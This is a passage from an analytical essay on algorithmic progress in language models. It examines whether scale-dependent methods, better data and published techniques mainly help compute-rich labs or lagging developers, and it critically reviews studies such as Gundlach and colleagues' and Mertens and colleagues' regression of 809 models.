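The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, under which model size and training text should grow about equally. If compute grows a hundredfold, Kaplan's rule makes the model about 29 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much text, whereas the Chinchilla law multiplies each by about ten.

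Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule, assuming that the Chinchilla law is true. They didn't run experiments on this. Their formula gives the following gains from switching to Chinchilla's rule.

| Training budget under Kaplan's rule | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 1 (no gain) |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8x |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4x |
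| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18x |

A university group working at 10¹⁹ FLOP could have ignored the correction to Kaplan's rule, but a lab that followed the original rule at 10²⁴ FLOP would have wasted more than nine-tenths of its compute. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the labs knows how many models developers trained by Kaplan's rule.

For a compute budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, they reconstruct a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. The Transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule, contributes 352x, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x, and all the scale-invariant methods together 2.6x. Since these gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by their logarithms, which attributes 88 percent of the total to the two scale-dependent changes. The total still falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, methods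 they left out, or errors in the curves.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes give only about a 20x gain, less than the 32x that ten years of chip improvements would give under Moore's law. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with large budgets more than those with small budgets.

However, the gains of 20x and 3,360x are for compute budgets about a million times apart. A run at the smaller budget, 10¹⁶ FLOP, takes one data-centre chip only minutes, and nobody trying to catch up with a leading lab trains at that scale. Between the two budgets, the gain grows on average about 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get a little under half of the leader's gain. That is a real disadvantage, but it's much smaller than the headline figures suggest, and the developer would still be far better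 off than without the methods.

### How far the curves can be trusted

All of this rests on very small models. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the conclusions about 2023 extend the fitted curves across several orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, suggested that extrapolating over five orders of magnitude was very ambitious and pointed out that scale dependence might itself vary with scale. Two curves that diverge between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP may not keep diverging at the same rate up to 10²².

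A small error in the slopes makes a huge difference over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues tried making the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then came out anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case, so the broad finding is sturdier than the number. (Readers may also meet a total above 20,000x, which comes from an earlier version of the paper and a later end date.)

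The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at large scale, but very little published work does the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could reduce the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD, an older optimizer, was inherently worse for Transformers than the newer Adam, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

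Even if the curves are right, they describe the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which both leading and lagging developers made years ago. Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers (explained below) seems to become about 63 percent more efficient each year, simply because compute grows. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same series stays twice as efficient throughout, so it shows no progress over time. To know who gains from publication now, we'd need to know whether newer methods are scale-dependent too.

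### A classification with few tests

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to classify some of them. They call a method compute-dependent if it brings little benefit at a small scale and a large one with more compute, and compute-independent if it brings similar benefits at both. They put four methods in the compute-dependent group:

- the Transformer, with an estimated gain of 20 to 50x
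- mixture-of-experts, 7 to 11x
- sparse attention, in which each token looks back at only a selection of earlier tokens, 4.8 to 7x
- multi-query attention, which saves memory when the finished model runs but gives no gain in training.

The compute-independent group includes rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and layer normalization, with gains of about 1.7x each. It also includes FlashAttention, which rearranges the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory and saves time but not FLOP. On these figures, the most valuable methods mostly need a lot of compute.

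However, the figures don't measure scale dependence. Most come from comparing two models in the paper that introduced the method, which gives the gain at one scale but doesn't show how that gain changes with scale. The classification relies on reasoning about where each method is most useful. Sparse attention, for example, counts as compute-dependent because it helps most with very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process. That may be true, but a small developer with long documents would also benefit.

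Sanderson and colleagues ran experiments on two versions of a small GPT-2-style model, with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how soon it reached a given loss. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Group | Gain, 50M parameters | Gain, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
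| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues tested only two of the four compute-dependent methods. They didn't implement mixture-of-experts or compare the Transformer with anything older, so the two methods with the largest claimed gains went untested. The two they did test were less harmful in the larger model, but still not helpful on this measure. However, in the larger model both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with gains below 1.

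The methods in the bottom row were expected to work equally well at any scale, but they lost about half of their combined value when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes so close together can't establish a trend, and stopping both models after the same number of steps may have affected the comparison. If the decline were real and continued, though, these methods would favour small developers.

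### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have very many parameters while using only a fraction of them for each token. Leading open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, use this design, so it matters whether its benefits grow with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as scale-invariant, with a gain of at most 2x. They took this estimate from other people's comparisons because mixture-of-experts is hard to implement and measure in very small models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes the estimate. It cites one paper that found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x at 10²⁰. In both papers, the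 advantage over an ordinary model increased with compute. If either paper is right, Gundlach and colleagues have understated how much of past progress favours large budgets.

The two higher estimates also don't fit a single rising curve, because the larger gain was measured with less compute. Differences in design probably explain part of this, since developers can choose the number and size of the experts. Sanderson and colleagues report a result closer to the low end, in which a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek matched Meta's ordinary 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 40 percent of the compute, a gain of 2.5x. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

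FLOP counts also leave out memory and networking requirements, which are harder for small developers to meet. All of the experts have to stay in memory even when most of them are idle, and a large model has to spread them over many chips that exchange data quickly. A developer with a modest cluster might therefore be unable to get the large gain that FLOP counts predict.

There is even less evidence about reinforcement learning. Developers train a reasoning model by having it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, and then reinforcing the successful attempts. Forethought thinks this is probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. It also thinks the method depends on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reinforce.

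Suppose a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning and lets it try each problem 16 times. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt will solve a problem at least once about 81 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it will do so about 0.16 percent of the time, and nearly all of the compute will go to attempts that teach it nothing. Reinforcement learning on GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time, as Epoch AI remarks, even with a perfect description of the method.

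Forethought adds that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Epoch AI also cites an experiment by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms made the training curve steeper. But nobody has published a curve that relates compute to the gain from reasoning training, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. Such a curve would be hard to produce because much of the benefit may lie in how a model handles unfamiliar problems, which researchers have no agreed way to measure, and because the result depends on every earlier stage of training.

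The obstacle described here is also a threshold in model ability, which isn't quite the same as an advantage that grows with budget. A developer below the threshold gains nothing from the published method. Once it has a strong enough starting model, either its own or one released by someone else, the method might work nearly as well for it as for the leader. Forethought's belief that reasoning training depends strongly on scale is reasonable, but little evidence supports it so far.

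### The case for data

The most important methods may lie outside architecture. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Its best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year, which would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, yet the two architectures aren't that different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress came from better training data and another large part from scale-dependent methods, but it is unsure whether even these together explain the full improvement.

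Researchers directly compared data and model design in experiments published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, a small set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is vast and heavily filtered. The researchers then trained models using different combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

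At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth 12.0x and better model recipes 3.7x. This is some evidence against the view that a few scale-dependent architectures explain most progress. Data recipes are published methods too, and these collections are free to download, so a developer with a small budget could have got the larger gain for little more than the cost of storage.

However, the model side of the experiment leaves out the switch to the Transformer, because GPT-2 already was one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the gain (again in logarithms) to that switch. The two studies agree fairly well on the period they both cover, and both find that later refinements to the Transformer gave only a small gain at small scale. The two kinds of gain also overlapped in the data experiment, where the newest recipe on the newest data achieved only about 15x over the oldest pair, rather than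 the 44x that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes program code, patents and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, presumably because such material doesn't help a model answer easy questions in everyday English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

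Data improvements may also become less valuable as compute budgets grow, and the researchers behind the experiment expect this for two reasons. A small model has little capacity, so learning from poor text leaves less room for what it could have learned from good text, whereas a large model can learn from both. Strict filtering also discards most of the text, so a developer with a huge compute budget would have to train on the remainder many times, which works less well than using fresh text of lower quality.

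*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, goes further. It found that filtering helps at small compute budgets but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. A method like that would have the opposite effect to the one in the opening example. If filtering were worth 4x to a laggard with 10²⁵ FLOP and 2x to a leader with 10²⁶, the leader's effective compute would fall from ten times the laggard's to five times.

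Other evidence points the opposite way. Gundlach and colleagues mention a study in which the right method of selecting data made the loss fall exponentially as the data grew, much faster than under an ordinary scaling law. They also note that most of the older web collections in one large comparison were within a factor of three of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. "Better data" covers filtering, new sources, text written by other models and problems for reinforcement learning, and these need not all depend on scale in the same way.

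### Methods that help small budgets most

Some methods favour small developers simply because they remove an obstacle that large developers don't face. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new use, usually requires enough memory to hold several numbers for every parameter. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, so it can run on far cheaper hardware. This also saves a leading lab money, but the lab could have fine-tuned the model anyway, whereas an academic with a single graphics card might not be able to do so without the method.

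Compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure memory savings like this one, or savings of time. In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, FlashAttention hardly changed the number of training steps needed, but it cut the smaller model's training time from 106 minutes to 83 and the larger model's from 484 minutes to 320. The larger model gained more, so methods that save memory don't always favour small developers.

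Histories of AI may greatly understate how many methods work better at small scale than at large scale. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A leading lab has good reason to discard such an idea, but a developer who never trains at large scale could keep using it. Studies that start from the components of today's best models will mostly find methods that worked at large scale, because the others fell out of use.

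### Did scaling shape the methods?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer an explanation of why the methods that we know about favour large budgets. Their paper concerns whether AI systems could speed up their own development, but an appendix deals with scale dependence. The usual model equates capability with effective compute:

C = A × T

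where C is capability, A is the quality of the available methods and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, they propose

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. Methods now help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them.

For example, if a laggard has T = 10, a leader has T = 100 (in arbitrary units), and A is 10, their capabilities are 100 and 1,000. If researchers then published enough new methods to raise A to 100, the leader's capability would rise to 10,000 and the laggard's would stay at 100. The laggard could read every paper and still gain nothing until it had more compute. If methods worked this way, the compute-decides view would be entirely right.

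Nobody claims that the real world is so extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual model is wrong because progress has mostly favoured large scales. "Conclusively" is too strong, given the size of the models tested and the length of the extrapolation.

They also suggest, more originally, that researchers may have found methods that favour scale because their own training runs were growing. Training budgets grew several-fold every year during this period, so a researcher at a growing lab had more reason to look for ideas that would help the next, larger run than for ideas that would only help a run of last year's size. Nobody would have looked for methods that needed vastly more compute than existed, since nobody could have tested them. On this account, scale dependence reflects where people searched rather than a fixed property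 of AI methods. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers might develop methods that made ever better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest this possibility but don't test it, though a figure elsewhere in their paper is consistent with it. They report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and many people have worked on training small copies of it as fast as possible. Progress at this fixed, modest scale was evidently not slow once people aimed for it. Part of the gain may come from using chips more efficiently, which saves time without saving FLOP, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 20x that Gundlach and colleagues found at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

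If the suggestion is right, who benefits from published methods will depend partly on who does the research. A lab that expects its budget to triple next year will look for different ideas than a lab that can't get more chips because of export controls. The second lab's methods should suit other compute-poor developers better, although leading labs can use them too.

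## How much do compute, shared methods and private techniques each explain?

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure how much methods matter to the models that developers actually release, which experiments on individual methods don't show. They gathered 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, worked out each model's training compute, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They then divided the differences in score among compute, progress shared across the field, advantages of particular developers, and whatever these three didn't explain.

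### The regression

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome while holding the others fixed. For model i, from developer j in period t, the equation is

Yᵢ = β₀ + β_c log(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

- Yᵢ is the log-odds of a correct answer, after a correction for lucky guesses.
- β₀ is a constant, the same for every model.
- β_c log(cᵢ) is the contribution of training compute, cᵢ. Each tenfold increase in compute adds β_c to the log-odds.
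- δₜ is the period effect, meaning how much better models became since the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) at the same compute and from the same kind of developer. This stands for shared progress.
- νⱼ is the developer effect, meaning how much better one developer's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. This is the "secret sauce" of the paper's title.
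- εᵢ is the remainder, which belongs to the individual model.

Ten major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, each have their own νⱼ. Each of the other developers is assigned one of three shared values, according to the size of its models.

Multiplying compute by M adds β_c log₁₀ M to the log-odds, so an effect of size δ has a compute-equivalent gain of M = 10^(δ/β_c). Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period and the last, and β_c is 0.79, so it had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

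The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the three estimates quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and far below the 16-fold to 60-fold a year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The MIRI paper measures how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, regardless of whose methods are responsible.

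### Compute at the top, methods lower down

Compute efficiency varied more between developers than between periods. Microsoft's and Nvidia's models performed as though they had about 61 times as much compute as small developers' models, and DeepSeek's as though they had 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely within each company. After adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

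These factors are large, but Mertens and colleagues estimate that the top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025. A developer with all the shared progress and the best private techniques in the sample would have gained a factor of about 460 over a small developer in the first period, less than a tenth of the growth in compute.

The table breaks down two changes, measured in log-odds. One is the rise in the best score from 30 to 85 percent. The other is the replacement of the smallest major-developer model that scored at least 15 percent with a much smaller one that scored slightly higher.

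| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. (The −1.3 arises because Llama 2 70B did better than its compute, date and developer would predict, and GPT-4.5 did worse.) This fits the view that compute is decisive. If methods contribute so little to the best score, developers can't make up for a shortage of chips by reading about them.

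Below the frontier, the results favour the catch-up view. The compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. But 15 percent is a low standard. It means getting just under a quarter of the questions right before the correction for guessing, when random answers would get a tenth. Shared progress also explains only about half of the 50-fold fall on a log scale. The other half comes from switching from Google to Nvidia, whose developer effect is about ten times as large. A laggard that received only the shared methods would have needed 7.5 times less compute.

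The paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues added up everything that lifted the top model above a baseline, and compute's share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. The published coefficients reproduce both shares if the baseline is a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The percentages are therefore compute's share of the top model's lead over a very small model, not over its rivals.

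To explain differences among models in general, the paper uses a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Compute explains 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models and 45 percent among the major developers' models. Depending on the sample, developer effects explain 14 to 34 percent, shared progress 3 to 10 percent, and factors specific to each model 32 to 47 percent.

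### How reliable are the compute figures?

OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. The paper's figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is based on *Models Table*, a list of estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times less, but it inferred this from benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute explains scores would be circular.

Evidence about the hardware also suggests that the paper's figure is too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the usual precision. Running at that speed for all 165 days, 100,000 chips would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and real training runs achieve well under half of the theoretical maximum.

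The 5,000-fold growth is mostly the result of starting from Llama 2 70B, which wasn't the leading model, and ending with a doubtful estimate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the first period, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times as much as Llama 2 70B. By Epoch AI's estimates, compute grew threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 22-fold from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 3, the largest run on its list.

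Mertens and colleagues recognize that the LifeArchitect.ai figures are very uncertain. They repeated the analysis without those figures and found that compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier. The top model then becomes DeepSeek-V3, whose compute figure has a different problem. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (DeepSeek, 2024), but Mertens and colleagues' figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a count of all the parameters. Counting only the active ones, over 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less.

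The effect on the result is large. Here the slope stays at 0.79, and each row starts from Llama 2 70B.

| Later model and source of its compute figure | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the improvement due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ | about 115% |
| GPT-4.5, Epoch AI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 6 × 10²⁵ | about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 25% |

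Correcting every model in the sample would also change the slope, probably making it steeper, because most of the inflated figures are for high-scoring models. Compute would then explain somewhat more than the table shows. But counting only the computation DeepSeek's chips performed, its model far outscored Llama 2 70B with only about four times the compute, and better methods explain most of the difference. Developers could settle this by disclosing their training compute, or at least their active parameters and token counts.

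### What everyone shares cancels out

The 3 to 10 percent for shared progress is the share of the variation in scores that it explains, not the value of publication. Suppose two developers release models in the same period, and both use every widely known method. The methods raise both scores equally, so they explain none of the difference between the models. But if the weaker developer had missed the previous 19 months of shared progress, its model's log-odds would have been 0.69 lower, and a score of 50 percent would have dropped 17 points to 33 percent.

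The period effects don't include methods that predate the sample. Nearly every model in the sample is a Transformer, so the Transformer's contribution is included in the constant and the compute slope instead. Yet Google's publication of the design in 2017 may have helped other developers more than any paper since.

The developer effects don't measure secrecy either. DeepSeek described V3's architecture and training in detail, but until other developers adopt those methods, the regression attributes any advantage from them to DeepSeek. If several leading labs privately discover the same trick, the regression may attribute the gain to shared progress instead. And because each developer's effect is constant over time, the gain from a secret method that a lab adopted halfway through the sample mostly ends up in the remainders for its later models.

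The estimates are also least precise for the labs whose secrets matter most. The study estimates that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fifth as efficient to more than 500 times as efficient. The study shows convincingly that Microsoft and Nvidia got more from each FLOP than small developers did, but it gives little idea of how far ahead OpenAI or Anthropic was in methods.

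To measure how much publication contributed, researchers would need a record of which methods each model used and when its developer adopted them. They could then check whether developers who lacked a method caught up with those who already had it after the method was published.

### Gains that grow with compute

In the main equation, shared progress (δₜ) raises the log-odds by the same amount at every compute budget. If newer methods help more at larger budgets, as the Transformer did, they raise the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and the regression attributes part of their effect to compute.

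Mertens and colleagues checked this by letting the compute slope differ between periods. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they conclude there is no evidence of a meaningful shift. That conclusion is correct but not very informative, because the confidence interval ranges from a fall of a third to a rise of more than 80 percent. Scale-dependent progress could have been substantial without showing up in this test.

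They also ran the regression separately on the major developers' 61 larger models and 61 smaller ones, and the results hint that the benefit of shared progress depended on scale. Converting the coefficients as before, shared progress was worth about 51 times as much compute for the larger models and only 1.7 times for the smaller ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from none. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that leading labs benefited far more than laggards from the same shared progress. But the compute slope for the larger models was also much flatter, at 0.47, and a flatter slope makes any improvement look equivalent to a larger increase in compute. Errors in the compute figures could have flattened it. With only 61 models in each half, this isn't strong evidence that the benefit depends on scale, but it's a good reason not to apply the 7.5-fold figure to every developer.

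Better evidence would come from training models with each year's standard recipe at several compute budgets, up to those of the leading labs. The labs probably have some of this data already, because they use small runs to forecast the results of large ones.

### Experiments and teachers

Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six gives the approximate compute for only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. Its ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster size, training time and price per chip-hour imply that the final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that its much-quoted figure of $5.6 million for V3 also excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

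Labs with the largest training runs also tend to run the most experiments, so the compute slope probably includes some of the benefit of methods those experiments found. If so, compute matters even more than the size of the final run suggests, because labs also use it to discover methods. But a published method could give a lagging lab some of the gain that the regression attributes to compute. Figures for each lab's total research compute would help separate the effects of compute and methods.

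Teacher models cause a bigger problem for the results below the frontier. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold fall, by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the rest with the larger model as its teacher. The paper lists Minitron's training compute as 10^21.4 FLOP, enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, so the figure evidently covers only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the original model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan UL2 needed. If that training is included, the compute behind the smallest qualifying model went up.

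Whether it should count is debatable. Nvidia already had the larger model, so its saving was real, but a developer that was behind and read about the technique would still need a strong model to shrink. The same question applies to Microsoft, the other developer at the top of the efficiency ranking, whose small Phi models learned partly from text that larger models generated. It also applies to DeepSeek-V3, which learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models.

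Released weights make these contributions even harder to separate. Most of the sample comes from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where 770 of the entries were built from only 211 base models. When an amateur fine-tunes Llama 2, Mertens and colleagues count Meta's training compute toward the result, although the amateur never had to buy it. A record of which models each model was built from or trained to imitate would show how much of the apparent efficiency came from reusing another model.

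### Published, leaked or rediscovered

A period effect includes anything that made models better over time across the field. Published methods contribute to it, but so do free datasets and every other channel by which methods spread, including the gossip among researchers that Epoch AI mentions. The 7.5-fold gain is the total from all these channels. It is an upper limit on what publication contributed during the sample only if publication had no effect on the other two terms, which is unlikely.

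Knowing when labs adopted a method would help to show how they got it. If most adopted it in the months after its paper appeared, publication was probably responsible, but if they were already using it, they got it some other way. Labs could check this in their internal records, but outsiders can only date a method from the models and reports that labs choose to release.

The period effects are 0.70 for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, and 0.69 for July 2024 to March 2025. Measured progress therefore stopped after the middle period, although developers kept publishing methods throughout.

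### Later evidence, and reasoning models

No one seems to have directly replicated the study yet. The closest work is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), who used some of the same leaderboard data. They asked how well the best models, rather than the average model, do at a given amount of pre-training compute. For each test, they fitted a curve that 98 percent of models should fall below, then checked whether the next period's models stayed below it.

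On MMLU-Pro, the best result for a given compute budget hardly improved from mid-2024 to March 2025. The share of new models under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 percent. This fits the flat period effects in the earlier paper, but the two analyses share data, so the confirmation isn't fully independent. On difficult math problems, newer models beat the old curve more often than expected if it still held.

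The choice of test therefore affects how important methods appear. Mertens and colleagues also found larger effects in math, where shared progress was worth 11 times as much compute and the gap between a developer's efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Zhang and colleagues offer a likely reason. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, models score close to the limit for their compute after pre-training on text, while later training adds much more in math and instruction-following. So MMLU-Pro may be one of the tests on which published methods look least valuable.

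It can also be a poor guide to which model people prefer. GPT-4.5 had the highest MMLU-Pro score in the sample, but in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Reasoning models strengthen the case that methods matter. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of them because nobody had published how much compute they use while answering. Including them made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. The sample ends in March 2025, just as these models were becoming dominant. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new training techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. By that rough estimate, a single family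 of techniques contributed more than all the shared progress in the regression.

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, whereas GPT-4.5 outperformed Llama 2 70B with more. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. An updated regression would need figures for the compute used in experiments and the compute reasoning models use to answer.

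## What does publication give a lagging developer that it could not get otherwise?

Finding out that a method works usually takes more resources than using it. Researchers have to test a new idea against the alternatives, often at several model sizes, and most of the alternatives fail. A developer who reads the paper can skip most of those tests. This is the strongest argument for the catch-up view, because the developers with the least compute are the least able to run the tests themselves.

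### What the search costs

Suppose a lagging developer has $100 million to spend on research and training compute, and a leading lab has $1 billion. There are eight plausible ways to train some new ability, only one of which works, and a fair test of each costs $5 million. Testing all eight costs $40 million. A developer that learns the right one from a paper repeats only that test, to check the result on its own models. This saves $35 million, which is 35% of the lagging developer's budget and 3.5% of the leading lab's.

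The laggard can now put $95 million into its final training run instead of $60 million, a 58 percent increase. The leader can put in $995 million instead of $960 million, an increase of less than 4 percent. The leader then spends about 10.5 times as much as the laggard on the final run, down from 16 times.

This result depends on the tests costing both developers the same. A leader planning a run ten times larger may need tests ten times larger, since many ideas that work well at small scale work less well at larger scale. Each test then costs the leader $50 million, and a paper from a university lets both developers make their final runs 58 percent larger, so the ratio stays at 10. But if the leader made the discovery itself, it has already spent its $400 million by the time it publishes, so only the laggard saves money and the ratio falls from 10 to 6.3. If the whole search costs $150 million,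 the laggard could not have completed it alone.

Some methods need hardly any search of this kind. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* notes that a faster way of doing the same calculation gives an identical result, so nobody has to train a large model to find out whether it harms performance. For such methods, publication mostly saves the lagging developer programming time.

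Actual spending suggests that searching is expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which both disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from each company's total and shares.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
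|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Zhipu AI, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes generating synthetic data and training models that the company never releases, so not all of it is search. OpenAI's total is also partly a guess, because Epoch AI added $3 billion of reported training costs to a research bill that OpenAI spreads over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two. Shares of spending may also overstate how much computation goes into experiments, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

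If followers can learn from leaders what works, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu AI doesn't. MiniMax is a doubtful case, though, because one video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of its final-run compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's compute spent on final runs drops to about 12 percent. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. They conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

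Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on whether labs with little compute can compete, argues from these figures that copying doesn't save followers enough for them to skip experiments. That's true, but the figures don't measure how much it does save. The laggard in the example could spend its $35 million testing seven ideas of its own. Its final run would then take 60 percent of its budget, the same share as without the paper, and anyone who looked only at that share would conclude that the paper had saved it nothing.

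The absolute amounts give more support to the view that publication helps lagging developers catch up. MiniMax spent about a fortieth of what OpenAI did on everything besides final training runs, but still produced competitive models. Some of that difference must come from MiniMax not having to rediscover what others had found, but OpenAI was also working on harder problems and more products, and published papers were only one of MiniMax's sources.

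### What a paper leaves out

A paper can describe a method accurately and still leave a reader with months of work finding good hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Bad settings can waste a run, and finding good ones takes many trial runs.

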